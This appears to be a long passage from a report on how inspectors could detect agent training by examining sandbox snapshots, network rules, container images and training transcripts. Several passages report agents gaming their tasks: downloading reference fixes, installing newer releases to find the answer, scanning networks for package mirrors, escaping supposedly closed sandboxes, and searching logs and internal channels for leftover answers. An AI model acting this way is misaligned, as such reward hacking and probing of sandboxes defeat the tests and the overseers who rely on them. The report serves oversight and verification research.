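Moonshot moved from containers to microVMs because aggressive agents had crashed or frozen the shared kernel, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's account of Moonshot's technical report and published code. In a microVM, an agent can mount disks, start containers or launch another virtual machine without touching the host machine's kernel. A memo explaining such a move would be far more useful to an inspector than the microVM setting alone, because a script that edits one file seldom crashes a kernel, so the crashes would suggest that agents were doing more complex work.

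The platform, AgentENV, creates its microVMs with Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon. Moonshot used AgentENV to create 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, an average of 34 per image. The total covers both training and evaluation, so separate averages can't be calculated from these figures.

AgentENV can save a running sandbox, release its processor time and memory, and later continue from the same instant. Moonshot has a strong reason to do this, because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model. In a one-hour session, that leaves little more than a minute of work. Published figures for the feature differ somewhat:

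| Measure | Moonshot's report, as codepointer gives it | AgentENV's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save a sandbox | 133 ms | Under 100 ms |
| Time to resume it | 49 ms | Under 50 ms |
| Memory promised to sandboxes, compared with what the machines have | Up to 6.5 times | 9.6 times |

AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* gives 133 and 49 milliseconds as the fastest times, so the typical wait may be longer. Either way, the wait is short compared with the time a model takes to write a command.

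Moonshot also pauses sandboxes so that training doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollouts. *Kimi K3* (2026), its paper on the model, lists "persistent rollout and sandbox states" among its advances in agentic training. If 1,000 rollouts are under way and the threshold is 80%, the system stops generating text once 800 have finished, and AgentENV pauses the sandboxes of the other 200. After the trainer updates the weights, those 200 rollouts continue from where they stopped, with the slightly changed model choosing the next action.

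If an inspector found that these pauses coincided with weight updates, that would be strong evidence of multi-turn training. Single-answer training wouldn't produce the pauses, because a half-written answer doesn't need a sandbox. Evaluation wouldn't explain the timing, because it doesn't update weights and evaluators normally want the same model to finish each task it starts. DeepSeek's mass pauses are weaker evidence, since its scheduler can interrupt an evaluation as easily as a training run.

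A developer can train agents without synchronized pauses, so their absence is weak evidence that it isn't training agents. Reflection's training is asynchronous, so the trainer updates the weights while rollouts continue and no pause is necessary. Amazon leaves its sandboxes running while they wait.

### Forking a sandbox

AgentENV can also fork a sandbox, turning one running machine into several independent ones:

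1. It pauses the original and saves its state.
2. It lets the original continue.
3. It starts the copies from the saved state, each with the same files and the same programs in mid-run.
4. The copies share memory until one of them changes something. That copy then receives its own version of the changed part.

Moonshot uses forks for grading. When an agent has finished, the grading program runs in a disposable copy, so it cannot alter the original. Amazon achieves a similar separation by moving a patch into a fresh pod, which works because a repair task produces a set of changed files. If the task were to leave a web server running with a new security certificate, a patch would not work because the result includes a running program, which a fork preserves.

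An inspector who finds forked sandboxes should check how many commands the model had run before the fork, because forking alone doesn't prove that the model took many steps. Someone training a model on single answers could prepare one sandbox, fork it ten times before running any of the model's code, and test a different finished script in each copy, just to avoid repeating the preparation. A fork after forty commands preserves their result, and there is little reason to do that except to judge the work so far or continue it. For instance, a trainer might try eight different next steps from the same halfway point and reward the ones that led to success.

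### What a saved machine can contain

A container image holds files and start-up settings. A saved microVM has three parts, which Cortex's *sandboxing agents part 2* lists as the state of the processor and devices, the memory, and the disk. In the invoice task from the first section, the image would contain Python and 400 spreadsheets. A snapshot from the middle of an attempt could also contain:

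- a half-finished script and a list of suspicious invoices, on the disk
- a Python session that has already loaded 150 of the spreadsheets
- the folder the shell is in, the variables it has set and the commands it has run but not yet written to its history file
- a search that was still running when the sandbox paused

An inspector could start a copy of the snapshot and examine the machine as the model left it. The snapshot would not contain the model's weights, because the model runs elsewhere, and it usually would not contain the reward either. How much of the model's reasoning it contains depends on where the harness runs. According to Open Source For You, AgentENV puts a small program for running commands inside each microVM, so the saved memory would mainly hold commands and results. If the harness also ran inside, as in LEGO-RL, the memory could contain the whole conversation.

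AgentENV's way of saving disks could also preserve some of the order of events. Each time it takes a snapshot, it closes the layer that has been collecting changes and puts an empty one on top. A sandbox saved six times could therefore have six layers of changes in sequence, with a script appearing in one layer and a corrected version two layers later. That sequence would be close to direct evidence that something tried, saw a result and tried again, but it survives only if nobody merges or deletes the layers.

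Saved memory alone is weaker evidence, because it can contain running programs before any task has begun. UCloud's *How Templates Work* describes a commercial service that starts a customer's programs, waits until they are ready, and saves the memory and files together as a template for new sandboxes. The useful traces are those left only by work on a task, such as the list of suspicious invoices.

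Saving a running program's memory doesn't require a microVM. A Kubernetes system described on BestHub uses CRIU, a Linux tool for freezing running programs, to save a pod's memory and files, and can then copy the pod. An inspector who searched only the microVMs could miss these snapshots.

AgentENV can store snapshots in shared storage, separate from the machine that made them, so some may outlast both the sandbox and the training run. But snapshots take up space, so developers have an ordinary reason to delete them when a rollout ends. An empty snapshot store a week after a training run would not be unusual.

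### The same functions for paying customers

Companies that rent out sandboxes offer nearly all of these functions. E2B suggests that customers save an agent's partial work to resume or fork later, and take a snapshot before a risky operation so they can undo it. Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots* describes saving libraries, changed files and memory, and starting several sandboxes from one snapshot to explore different paths. NeevCloud's *Agent Service API* lets customers pause a sandbox to stop paying for its running time, but its snapshots so far save only the disk.

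Hosting would explain a half-finished task in a snapshot just as well as training would. Either way, an agent worked over many steps, but a hosted agent belongs to a customer, and the host's own models may not have learned anything from its work.

AgentENV's code can't show whether it is being used for training. Codepointer found no reinforcement learning code in it, because a separate program directs the training and sends AgentENV instructions. AgentENV accepts the same requests as E2B's service, so a program written for E2B can use it with little more than a change of server address. Anyone can install AgentENV, so finding it on a developer's machines is only weak evidence of training.

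Alibaba Cloud, which supplied sandboxes for Kimi, says Moonshot needed them for both its online service and its model training. The online service included agents for research, presentations and data analysis, and handled tens of thousands of user requests at once. Alibaba Cloud also says that long-running agents in general need to be paused and resumed. If an inspector at Moonshot found a paused sandbox with a half-written presentation in it, a user's interrupted session would explain it at least as well as a training run.

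Training and customer use are easier to tell apart when there are many sandboxes. A trainer like Moonshot's pauses hundreds of unfinished rollouts together and resumes them after an update, while users stop and return at their own times. Moonshot's grading forks run a checking program, return a score and end, but users who fork a sandbox generally want to continue different pieces of work. A host also bills its customers, so their sandboxes should belong to many accounts with matching invoices. If thousands of forked sandboxes belong to one internal account, and each ends when a program returns a score, the developer can't plausibly attribute them to customers.

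## Network rules: what they permit on paper and what the sandbox could reach

A sandbox's egress rules specify which outside computers it may contact. The destinations a developer allows are a clue to the task, and a sandbox with access to the open internet lets a model do more than a closed one. Both inferences assume that the written rules were enforced, but Amazon and Anthropic have each found sandboxes where they weren't.

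### Where a rule can live

The invented rule in the first section was a Kubernetes network policy. Kubernetes stores these policies, but the cluster's network plugin, separate software that connects the pods, has to enforce them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a policy has no effect if the plugin doesn't support network policies. The cluster still lists the policy, and its text is the same whether or not it is enforced. An inspector who receives a policy should therefore ask which plugin the cluster used and how the developer had set it up.

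A pod can contact any address until a policy restricts it. When several policies apply to the same pod, it can reach any address that at least one of them allows. If one policy allows a single internal address and another allows everything, the pod can reach everything. A strict policy found in a folder is therefore weak evidence of what the pod could reach, unless the folder contains all the other policies that applied to it.

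Amazon's service account for Sandman can't create network policies, so Yan and colleagues put a packet filter inside each pod. Two small setup containers configure the filter before the sandbox starts. They have permission to change the pod's network settings, but the sandbox's own container doesn't, so code from a model can't undo the filter's rules even though it runs as administrator. One set of rules, the outbound guard, blocks all outgoing traffic except connections within the pod and replies to outside callers such as the harness.

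In LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues put the network restrictions in a sidecar, a helper container that runs next to the sandbox's container. The sidecar has privileges that the agent lacks, and the agent can't modify it. DeepSeek's DSec filters traffic from outside the sandbox. When it creates a sandbox, software on the host machine attaches a filter written in eBPF, a system for running small programs in the Linux kernel. According to Huang and colleagues, the filter checks the traffic's address, port and protocol and rejects whatever is not on that sandbox's list.

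The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's arrangement, which is the most elaborate. A separate component receives all traffic from a sandbox and opens a new connection on the sandbox's behalf if the policy allows it. The component uses gVisor's networking code but works equally well when a microVM isolates the sandbox. It can filter traffic by address, domain name or the identity of an encrypted site. Permitted traffic then passes through a service shared by the whole cluster.

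| Where the rule is | Example | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes network policy | The standard method | Every policy for the pod, and the network plugin's settings |
| Filter inside the pod | Amazon | The setup containers in the manifest, and the rules they install |
| Sidecar | LEGO-RL | The helper container's image and settings |
| Filter on the host | DeepSeek | The creation request, later changes to the rule, and the host's filters |
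| Separate network component | Reflection | The egress policy, and the shared service's logs |

A developer could use any of the last four without a Kubernetes network policy, so a search for such policies would miss the rules entirely. Searching the task image would be no better. Reflection's sandboxes do contain one trace, the company's own certificate authority, which lets the company read encrypted traffic. But many companies install one on their employees' laptops for the same purpose, so it is evidence of little beyond monitoring.

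### No access, one package index, and the open web

A rule that blocks all outgoing traffic suggests that the task needs nothing from outside, but it barely helps to identify agent training. Amazon ran four campaigns of multi-turn training on the same kind of repair task, and applied its outbound guard to no sandboxes in the first two and to every sandbox in the last two. About 120,000 rollout pods ran without the guard and 1.1 million ran with it.

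A rule that blocks network access is barely evidence of agent training. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1 because people have many other ordinary reasons to use it. People who train agents do have a good reason to block access, since agents downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases before LEGO-RL had its defences. But someone who scores single answers also wants test results that don't depend on whether a website is up, an evaluator worries that published solutions will be found, and a hosting company doesn't want a customer's code to attack strangers.

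A "no access" rule applies only to the sandbox. If the harness runs on another machine, it can search the web there and add the results to the model's input, so the model can read web results even though its sandbox has no connection.

DeepSeek's sample request is more specific, allowing Python packages from PyPI but denying JavaScript packages from npm. This fits the image's likely task of repairing the Python project Sphinx. A developer who only wanted the software to install could have left both registries open, so someone seems to have considered what code inside the sandbox might fetch. But an evaluator, or a cautious engineer scoring scripts, might take the same care.

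A rule that allows PyPI also lets agents install newer releases of Sphinx, which may already contain the fix. Huang and colleagues report that agents installed newer package releases to look for the functionality they were supposed to write. Agents also obtained code hosted on GitHub through Go module proxies, servers that pass on packages for the Go programming language. A rule that blocks GitHub but allows such a proxy can therefore still let agents obtain code hosted there.

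These reports are much better evidence of agent activity than the rules DeepSeek wrote in response. An agent that scans the network for a reachable package mirror, as some of DeepSeek's did, is exploring its environment and acting on what it finds. An inspector should therefore ask for the incident reports and discussions behind a network rule. A developer could remove these records from the folder too, but might not think of them as sandbox configuration.

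Reflection can direct package requests to a selected snapshot of a registry. If an inspector found thousands of tasks, each with a snapshot from just before the task's fix, the developer was probably trying to stop something inside the sandbox from looking up the answer. This would be evidence against a claim of single-answer training, as is LEGO-RL's hiding of the repository history, but it would fit evaluation about as well as agent training.

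Access to the open web can be very weak evidence of agent training, because a Kubernetes pod has it by default. A rule that explicitly permits contact with a search service is stronger evidence. DeepSeek's search agents need such a service, whereas a model in single-answer training would never read the search results. A developer who wanted web pages in a prompt would fetch them before the model begins, and would not need to do so from the scoring sandbox. Single-answer training is therefore a poor explanation for the rule, but the rule could still be there for evaluation or for hosting a product, such as a research assistant that customers use.

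The most revealing destination may be an internal model server. LEGO-RL's harness contacts the model from inside the sandbox, so the firewall must leave a path to the model's server. A sandbox that can reach a model server and nothing else probably contains a harness. The main alternative is a grading program that uses another model to judge the answer. Timing would help distinguish the two, because a harness contacts the model throughout the session, while a grading program does so only when there is an answer to grade. Before drawing either conclusion, the inspector would have to find out what runs at the permitted address.

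### Rules that change during a task

DeepSeek can change a running sandbox's network rule as the task moves between stages with different needs. LEGO-RL's firewall also has separate settings for each phase. For instance, a task might have access to a package index during installation and lose it before the agent starts work.

A sandbox's network rule can change while the sandbox is running, so a copy of the rule shows only what was permitted when the copy was made. A copy made during installation would show an open package index, while one made ten minutes later might show no access. The request that created the sandbox contains only the rule it started with.

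A dated series of changes to the network rules would be much stronger evidence. Two stages, with network access during installation and none during the tests, are consistent with scoring a single answer. A 15-minute stage between them with its own rule is harder to explain if the model only submits a finished answer, though it could still be part of an evaluation.

At DeepSeek, the training framework specifies the permissions for each task, so a record of who requested a change to the network rules might lead the inspector to a particular job. That job could be an evaluation rather than training.

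### Six pods with the wrong label

During one of their checks on tasks before training, Amazon's engineers found that six pods in their own cluster had a label marking outbound access as denied, but all six reached the internet.

The label had no effect on the network. Only a patched version of the program that creates pods, used for the last two campaigns, installed the outbound guard. The six pods had the label without the guard. Amazon has since changed the program so that it attaches the label only when it also installs the guard, and test connections from pods created by the new version failed, as intended.

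The fault was rare. Another 2,540 pods in the same namespace had the label, and every one of them had the guard. An inspector who trusted the label would have been right about 99.8% of the pods, and one who tested 100 pods at random would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the six:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{2546}\right)^{6} \approx 0.21$$

Testing one pod from each version of the program that creates the pods would be far more efficient, because the version caused the fault. This requires the developer's deployment history, which a folder of manifests won't normally include.

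The outbound guard also did not restrict incoming connections. In a separate check, an unrelated pod in the cluster sent commands to sandboxes that had the guard, and the sandboxes ran them. Sandman now requires a secret token with every call except health checks, and a second guard lets only the trainer's pods and the host machine reach the command port. Together, the two guards raise the typical time to create a pod from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

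None of the four campaigns had this inbound protection. Yan and colleagues observed no misuse, but they hadn't audited for it. A command in one of those sandboxes almost certainly came from the training job, but the network settings did not guarantee it. If a developer claimed that some other program had sent the commands, the inspector would need the trainer's records to check the claim.

### A probe that compares declared and actual conditions

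Sandman now has a small program, the in-pod probe, that checks a pod's conditions before grading. It tests whether the pod can reach outside addresses and reads the processor allowance, memory limit, user account, time limit, time zone and hash seed (a number that controls some of Python's randomness). It compares each result with what the job declared.

The probe found a mismatch between 8 and 16 GiB of memory in 116 of 7,514 stored readings, from 85 pods. An inspector who estimated a training run's size from the declared memory would have been wrong by a factor of two for those pods.

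Amazon's engineers tested the probe by giving it false declarations in 240 new pods. It rejected all of them, but the false values covered only the time limit and the hash seed. Yan and colleagues report no such test of the network setting, which was the one that had been wrong in the six pods.

A setting stays unverified if the job doesn't declare it or the probe can't read it. Omitting a setting can also cause errors. One grading program specified no time limit, so it fell back on a default of 300 seconds, which cut off longer tests and made correct patches fail. The probe now rejects grading programs that don't specify a time limit.

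The check takes place just before grading, which happens in a different pod from the one where the model worked. A closed grading pod is decent evidence that the developer's software can close pods, but the model's own pod needs a separate check. (Whether inspectors could use a probe like this is a question for a later section.)

### Repairs that pass only with a connection

Network access can also change a model's reward. Amazon's engineers took the 500 reference patches from SWE-bench Verified, all of them known repairs, and graded each under 16 combinations of settings, twice per combination. The verdict stayed the same for 481. For 15, it depended on the conditions, and in 11 of those cases the cause was denied outbound traffic. The other four depended on processor settings. (Two more patches failed because of faults in their images, and two gave inconsistent results even under the same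 settings.)

Eleven in 500 is only 2.2%, which is easy to overlook, but a model that correctly solved one of those tasks in a closed sandbox would have received no reward. A larger check of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks found 115, or 4.8%, whose verdict depended on the conditions they ran under. Amazon's check before training catches such tasks if it runs under the same settings as the training job. It rejected a Sphinx task, `sphinx-8475`, when outbound access was denied. None of the four campaigns trained on a SWE-bench Verified task known to depend on such conditions.

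These tasks could give an inspector an independent test of a network rule. If a developer's files list every sandbox as closed, but the grading records include passes on tasks that fail without a connection, the sandboxes were probably open. The developer might have an innocent explanation, because an engineer can pack the missing resources into the image, as Du and colleagues do for grading. The inspector could check the image for those resources. A dishonest developer could falsify the grading records, but would first have to know which of several hundred tasks need a connection.

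The absence of such tasks from a training list is weaker evidence. The developer may have graded offline and removed whatever failed, but may also never have had those tasks, or may have dropped them because the model always solved them.

### Outside connections and the records they leave

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that misconfigured environments used to evaluate its models had internet access they were not meant to have. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems from sandboxes meant to be closed.

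Unexpected outside traffic from such a sandbox is good evidence that a network rule failed or was missing, but it is little help in determining whether anyone was training a model. An inspector might take it as evidence that the developer was training a model to use the web, but in Anthropic's case it would have come from an evaluation that should have had no connection.

Traffic logs are more useful than any copy of a rule. Reflection's shared egress service records which sandbox made each request. If a sandbox requested a package in its second minute, a documentation page in its fifth and another package in its ninth, something inside was probably reading the results and deciding what to request next. A fixed installation script would more likely send its requests in quick succession. A standard Kubernetes network policy does not log traffic, so a developer who relies on one may have no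 comparable record to hand over.

Even Reflection's log covers only traffic that passes through the service. If a fault let a sandbox connect directly, as Amazon's six pods did, the log would contain no traffic from it, just as it would for a closed sandbox. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector would need records from equipment that all outgoing traffic has to cross, such as the data centre's outer firewall.

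## What cleaning removes from an image and what it leaves

A task image may lack build scripts, caches and meaningful names because its developer was hiding agent training, or simply because the developer followed Docker's manual. How much a bare image counts as evidence depends on how often honest developers also clean theirs. The weight of any remaining traces depends on how hard they would have been for a dishonest developer to remove.

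### Cleaning for ordinary reasons

Docker's *Building best practices* recommends that a finished image contain only the files the application needs to run. The usual method is a multi-stage build, which Docker's *Multi-stage builds* explains. An engineer divides the build into stages and copies only chosen results into the final image. In the Java example in Docker's *Image-building best practices*, one stage contains the source code and a build tool called Maven, and produces a single packaged file. The final image combines that file with a web server and omits the source code and Maven, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

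SWE-bench's build also has stages, but Epoch AI points out that it is not a multi-stage build in Docker's sense. Each stage keeps all the files from the one before, which is why the setup scripts are still in the Django image. Converting the build to Docker's recommended multi-stage form could remove those scripts as a side effect.

Docker's advice suits finished applications better than task images. An online shop doesn't need a compiler, but a model that repairs a Java program does, and so does the program that tests the repair. A compiler in an otherwise tidy image is therefore modest evidence that someone expected to build code there.

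DeepSeek cleans its environments to protect its scores. Agents build many of them and may leave the reference answer on the disk. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek deletes leftover build data before it saves an environment, and gives the agents that build environments different accounts from those that later work in them. These precautions make sense because agents have searched DeepSeek's log files and internal communication channels for leftover answers. But the cleaning probably also removes trial scripts and notes that would have shown how the environment was built.

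DeepSeek also merges neighbouring layers before any sandbox uses them, up to a size limit of, for example, 3 GB, because mounting many layers slows the start of a container. In the Django image, separate layers show that one step installed Python and a later one fetched the repository. Merging those layers would keep the files but remove the record of the order of the steps.

The stored images also lack DeepSeek's toolkits, including its harness, because DSec assembles each environment only when a sandbox starts. Keeping a harness out of stored images takes little engineering work, since DeepSeek's engineers added only about 30 lines of code to the Docker program that starts containers to insert the extra layers.

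A bare image is weak evidence that a developer is concealing agent training, because many honest developers also have reasons to clean their images. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of developers who conceal agent training and 60% of honest developers would present bare images. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so an inspector who began with even odds of concealment would end at 3 to 2.

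Images can also be made much smaller without removing much of their content. Epoch AI reduced its 2,290 SWE-bench images from 684 to 67 GiB, mainly by moving files that many tasks share, such as Django's version history, into common layers. It set out to keep each image identical to the original, so an inspector loses almost no information from the tenfold reduction.

### What stays behind by accident

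Many developers clean their images badly or not at all. Researchers have mostly studied keys and passwords left in images, since attackers can use them. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, examined 337,171 images. Most came from Docker Hub, the largest public collection, where the team searched for common technologies and took one image from each repository. The rest came from 8,076 privately run registries that anyone on the internet could read.

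The team searched files, archives and environment variables for patterns typical of private keys and API secrets, which let one program use another company's service. It then discarded test keys and placeholders, including a sample key from Amazon's documentation that appeared 291,949 times. That left 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets in 28,621 images, or 8.5% of the total.

Many creators probably didn't know their images contained private data. About 30% of the private keys were generated automatically when a build step installed a server for remote logins. Most of the API secrets came from files that the creators had copied into the image. Some images contained a Firefox cache from which a stranger could retrace the creator's browsing.

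Deleting a file later in the build may not remove it from the image. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes a build that copies in a settings file, uses it and then deletes it. Programs in the container can no longer open the file, but an earlier layer still contains it, and anyone with the image can extract it. Merging those layers would normally remove the hidden copy, so DeepSeek's merging, though meant for speed, could destroy this kind of evidence.

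Other counts vary widely. The same article reports a scan of 15 million images in which 3.1 million, about a fifth, contained at least one secret. heise online's *More than 10,000 Docker Hub Images Contain Secret Credentials* reports a smaller count by researchers at the security company Flare. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) describes a scan of 52,895 of the images with the widest reach. One program, TruffleHog, flagged possible secrets in 76.9% of them, but the team's hand-labelling indicated that 99.7% of its hits were not credentials.

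Kapelinski and colleagues also ran three programs that look for known security flaws. Only 2.7% of the flaws appeared in all three sets of results, and 66.8% appeared in just one. One of the programs failed on about a fifth of the images. An automatic search for signs of agent training could easily have the same problems. It could raise many false alarms, and finding nothing would not guarantee that an image contains no such signs. A search for the word "rollout", for example, would also find Kubernetes software, where the word means replacing one version of an application with the next.

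Public images are an imperfect guide to a company's internal ones. Internal images might be cleaner, since Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 6.3% of images from private registries and 9.0% of those from Docker Hub. They might also be messier, because their creators don't expect a stranger to read them. A large collection offers more chances for a mistake, but perhaps not many more. If each of 50 unrelated images had an 8.5% chance of containing a secret, the chance of finding at least one would be

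$$1 - (1 - 0.085)^{50} \approx 0.99$$

But a developer often builds thousands of task images with one script. If the script has a mistake, it affects all of them; otherwise they are all clean. The chance of finding anything could therefore be much closer to 8.5%.

Most leftover secrets identify a person, a company or a service and reveal little about what the image was for. A private key can be more useful if a running machine also uses it. Dahlmanns and colleagues matched 740 of the keys to 275,269 machines on the internet. An inspector could use the same method to connect an image to the machines that ran it, but each key matched 372 machines on average, so a match may not identify a specific one.

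### How much of an image a run needs

A developer could seemingly remove much more from an image than Docker recommends, because a typical run reads very little of it. Huang and colleagues measured this in a sample of DeepSeek's container images. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Language of the task | Image size | Share of data read | Amount read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.43 GB |
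| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.55 GB |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.11 GB |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.40 GB |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.36 GB |

On these figures, the sampled runs left 87% to 96% of the data untouched, but another run may need different files. If eight attempts at a Python task read 0.36 GB each, together they have used between 0.36 GB of the image, if they all read the same files, and 2.88 GB, if they have no files in common. The real figure is probably near the lower end, since every attempt loads Python and runs much the same tests. Deletion is still risky, because one attempt might open a library's documentation, another might compile part of the library, and a ninth might need a file that none of the first eight opened.

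The amount that can safely be removed is also harder to determine for multi-turn training than for single-answer training. An agent chooses which files to open, and its choices change as it learns, whereas a scoring program reads roughly the same files every time.

DeepSeek avoids the problem by keeping the complete images in shared storage and fetching data only when a program reads it, which brings most of the benefits of a smaller image. It did select a 30 TB subset for the cloud machines it rents at busy times, based on records of which files production runs had read. This subset covers 70% of container tasks. The remaining tasks need files outside it, so they stay on DeepSeek's own machines.

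In *The Cure is in the Cause*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when software automatically deletes unread files. They took the 20 most downloaded application containers on Docker Hub, including several web servers and databases, and wrote two to seven typical jobs for each. Two existing tools, Cimplifier and SlimToolKit, recorded which files each container used during those jobs and deleted the rest. A container passed if it could still do all the jobs.

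Only 7 containers passed with Cimplifier, and they were 51% smaller on average. With SlimToolKit, 8 passed, and they were 55% smaller on average. The others often failed because the tools had missed files that the container needed. Both tools began recording only after the container had started, so they could delete a file that the container reads during start-up. They also missed files used by certain commands, such as `chown`, which changes a file's owner.

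Zhang and colleagues then built BAFFS, which works within the filesystem and so detects reads that the other tools miss. All 20 containers passed, and more than half shrank by over 60%. The web server httpd went from 141 MB to 7 MB. In a harder test, the team let BAFFS observe only the most basic job for each container and then tried all the jobs, and 18 of the 20 passed. Ghost, a publishing program, had lost its site map, and httpd could no longer list the contents of a directory.

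Losing a function in two containers out of 20 might be acceptable when the goal is to save disk space, but it would be a serious fault in training. At the same rate, a developer with 10,000 task images would damage about 1,000 of them, and a missing file can make a correct repair fail its tests and earn no reward. The rate for agents could well be higher, because they attempt a much wider range of tasks than the two to seven jobs in the study.

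Slimming can also add evidence. SlimToolKit saves any changes that occur while it is recording, so a slimmed MongoDB database still contained the entries that the test jobs had written. The surviving files can be informative too. If a developer slimmed an image by recording real sessions, and the remaining files include a text editor, a search tool and the project's documentation, a person or an agent probably worked there, because a program that only runs tests would need none of them.

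LogicStar's compact SWE-bench images have a similar side effect. LogicStar ordered each project's tasks chronologically and built each image on top of the previous one. A late image in the chain therefore includes the layers of earlier tasks, and someone inspecting only that image could tell that those tasks exist. Django needed two chains because Docker allows at most 125 layers per image.

### Descriptive, functional and relational traces

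A developer could remove some traces in an afternoon, but removing others would stop the training. Traces can be sorted by what they do. Descriptive traces, such as names and labels, help people identify things. Functional traces are things the task needs. Relational traces connect a sandbox to something outside it, such as a trainer. The sections below give rough estimates, based on how the systems work, of how difficult or disruptive removal would be.

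| Traces | Cost of removal | What would break |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: names, labels, build history, Git history | Hours or days | Programs that find images or pods by name, and some builds |
| Functional: repository, tests, tools | High, unless the developer stores them elsewhere | The tests, and with them the rewards |
| Relational: links to a trainer, volumes, timing, network records | From one line of code to impossible, depending on who has the records | Cleanup after crashes, billing and the search for faults |

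The absence of descriptive traces is weaker evidence than the absence of any other kind, because they are so easy to remove. The main obstacle to removing them is that engineers use them. Someone who gives 10,000 images random names has to keep a list of which image belongs to which task, and that list would be more useful to an inspector than the original names.

Minor tidying can also break builds. To save space, an engineer at Epoch AI used a standard setting to switch off the cache of pip, Python's package installer. Some of the images then failed to build, because the oldest tasks use versions of pip that crash with that setting. Finding the cause and a way around it took about a day.

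Some software depends on its Git history. For example, certain Python packages work out their version number from Git tags, so deleting the history can break their installation. The history is therefore slightly more likely than a name to survive cleaning. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* notes that, unless someone explicitly cleans it, the history in such images extends to the day someone copied the repository, which gives an inspector an approximate date for the copy.

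Renaming a public image leaves its layers and their digests unchanged. Kapelinski and colleagues mapped the layers of 5.6 million public repositories, and an inspector could use a similar map to identify the public image a developer started from. Merging the layers, as DeepSeek does, would prevent matching by layer, but an inspector could still compare individual files because merging doesn't change their contents.

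Functional traces are much harder to remove while training continues, because a model can't repair a missing repository and a grading program can't grade without tests. A developer could still try to delete everything else, then check each task with a known correct repair. For a company like DeepSeek, this check would take little capacity, since its 155,761 workspaces equal about 5% of the sandboxes that one DSec unit starts in a day. But a known repair only confirms that grading still works. It doesn't test the files that an agent might use while looking for the repair, and a model without them might learn less.

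Functional files are easier to move than to delete, and DeepSeek and LEGO-RL already keep their harnesses outside the task images. But the files still have to be stored somewhere, and the system needs an instruction to fetch them.

Cleaning an image doesn't affect most relational traces, because they are stored in other records. The consequences of removing them vary more than for the other two groups. An owner reference is a few lines in a manifest, and a developer who removes it only needs another way to delete abandoned sandboxes. The entry that attaches a volume is just as short, but if the volume contains the harness, the sandbox won't work without that entry.

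Timing is different because the developer never wrote it into a file. The developer can delete the record of a sandbox's waits for the model but can't easily prevent the waits. They may also show up in several records, including processor use, network traffic and the log of the GPU job. If a developer deletes one record and forgets another, the remaining records may show thousands of busy sandboxes that are missing from the first. Some records may also be out of the developer's reach. When DeepSeek rents cloud machines, for instance, the company that owns them presumably keeps its own billing records.

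Relational records are therefore hard to falsify after the fact, but a developer can choose not to keep them. Traffic logs take up space, and many companies delete them on a schedule. An empty archive is weak evidence of concealment if the deletion schedule was in place before the inspection, and considerably stronger evidence if the developer shortened the schedule a week before the inspector arrived.

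### Substituted files

These drawbacks of cleaning apply only to files that the developer is using. A developer could leave the training system alone and hand over a cleaned copy of the folder, and nothing would break because nothing runs from the copy. So even functional traces are robust only if the inspector receives the files that the sandboxes actually started from.

An image's digest offers some protection if it appears in a log from the time of training, because a substitute with different contents won't match it. Amazon specified its images by digest, so this could work there. A log that contains only tags offers no such protection. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since the developer may have lost the image and rebuilt it.

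DeepSeek's method inserts layers above the stored ones, so files in an inserted layer take precedence over stored files with the same names. A stored image could therefore contain one version of a test program while every sandbox ran another. Even a genuine, unaltered image may not show which files a model worked with.

A developer who forges files has to make them consistent with one another, and small details can expose the forgery. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The task's image included a copy of jq which showed that the image was built after the bug was fixed. A developer who claimed to have built the image in 2019 would have had trouble explaining that copy.

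Forging thousands of consistent images would be a lot of work, but a developer would seldom need to do it. A genuine Django image fits multi-turn and single-answer training equally well, so a dishonest developer could hand it over unchanged. The developer would more likely falsify the short script that drives the run, since the two kinds of training can differ there by a single loop, and the same false script could accompany any number of genuine images.

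## Proposals for inspecting training, and how a configuration could be tied to a run

If a developer hands over genuine images with a false driving script, an inspector will find very little in the folder to reveal the deception. The inspector needs a way to establish that these files are the ones that ran. A brief search found no published proposal for doing this with container images or sandbox settings. The closest work is on verifying large training runs, which poses a similar problem because a developer could describe one run and carry out another.

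### What an inspector would see under the published proposals

The idea of checking a run against its own records goes back at least to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who proposed this procedure:

1. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints).
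3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, checks them for tampering, and asks for the transcript behind each stored hash. At this stage the developer supplies the transcripts only as hashes.
4. The developer loads the real transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. A program there repeats short segments of the training.
5. Other programs check whether the transcript complies with the rule, so the inspector never reads the raw data.

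To repeat a segment, the program starts from a saved checkpoint $W_i$, applies the next $k$ updates and compares its result $W'_{i+k}$ with the checkpoint that the developer recorded:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences between machines.

An authentic training transcript would be better evidence of agent training than any sandbox file. Shavit lists the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning as one thing an inspector could check. In multi-turn training, the data would consist of rollouts, and the trainer has to separate the model's words from the sandbox's output because only the model's words enter the update. A program could use this separation to count the turns. The developer would gain little by relabeling the rollouts as ordinary text, since the tool-only rule also forbids teaching a model to imitate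 agents.

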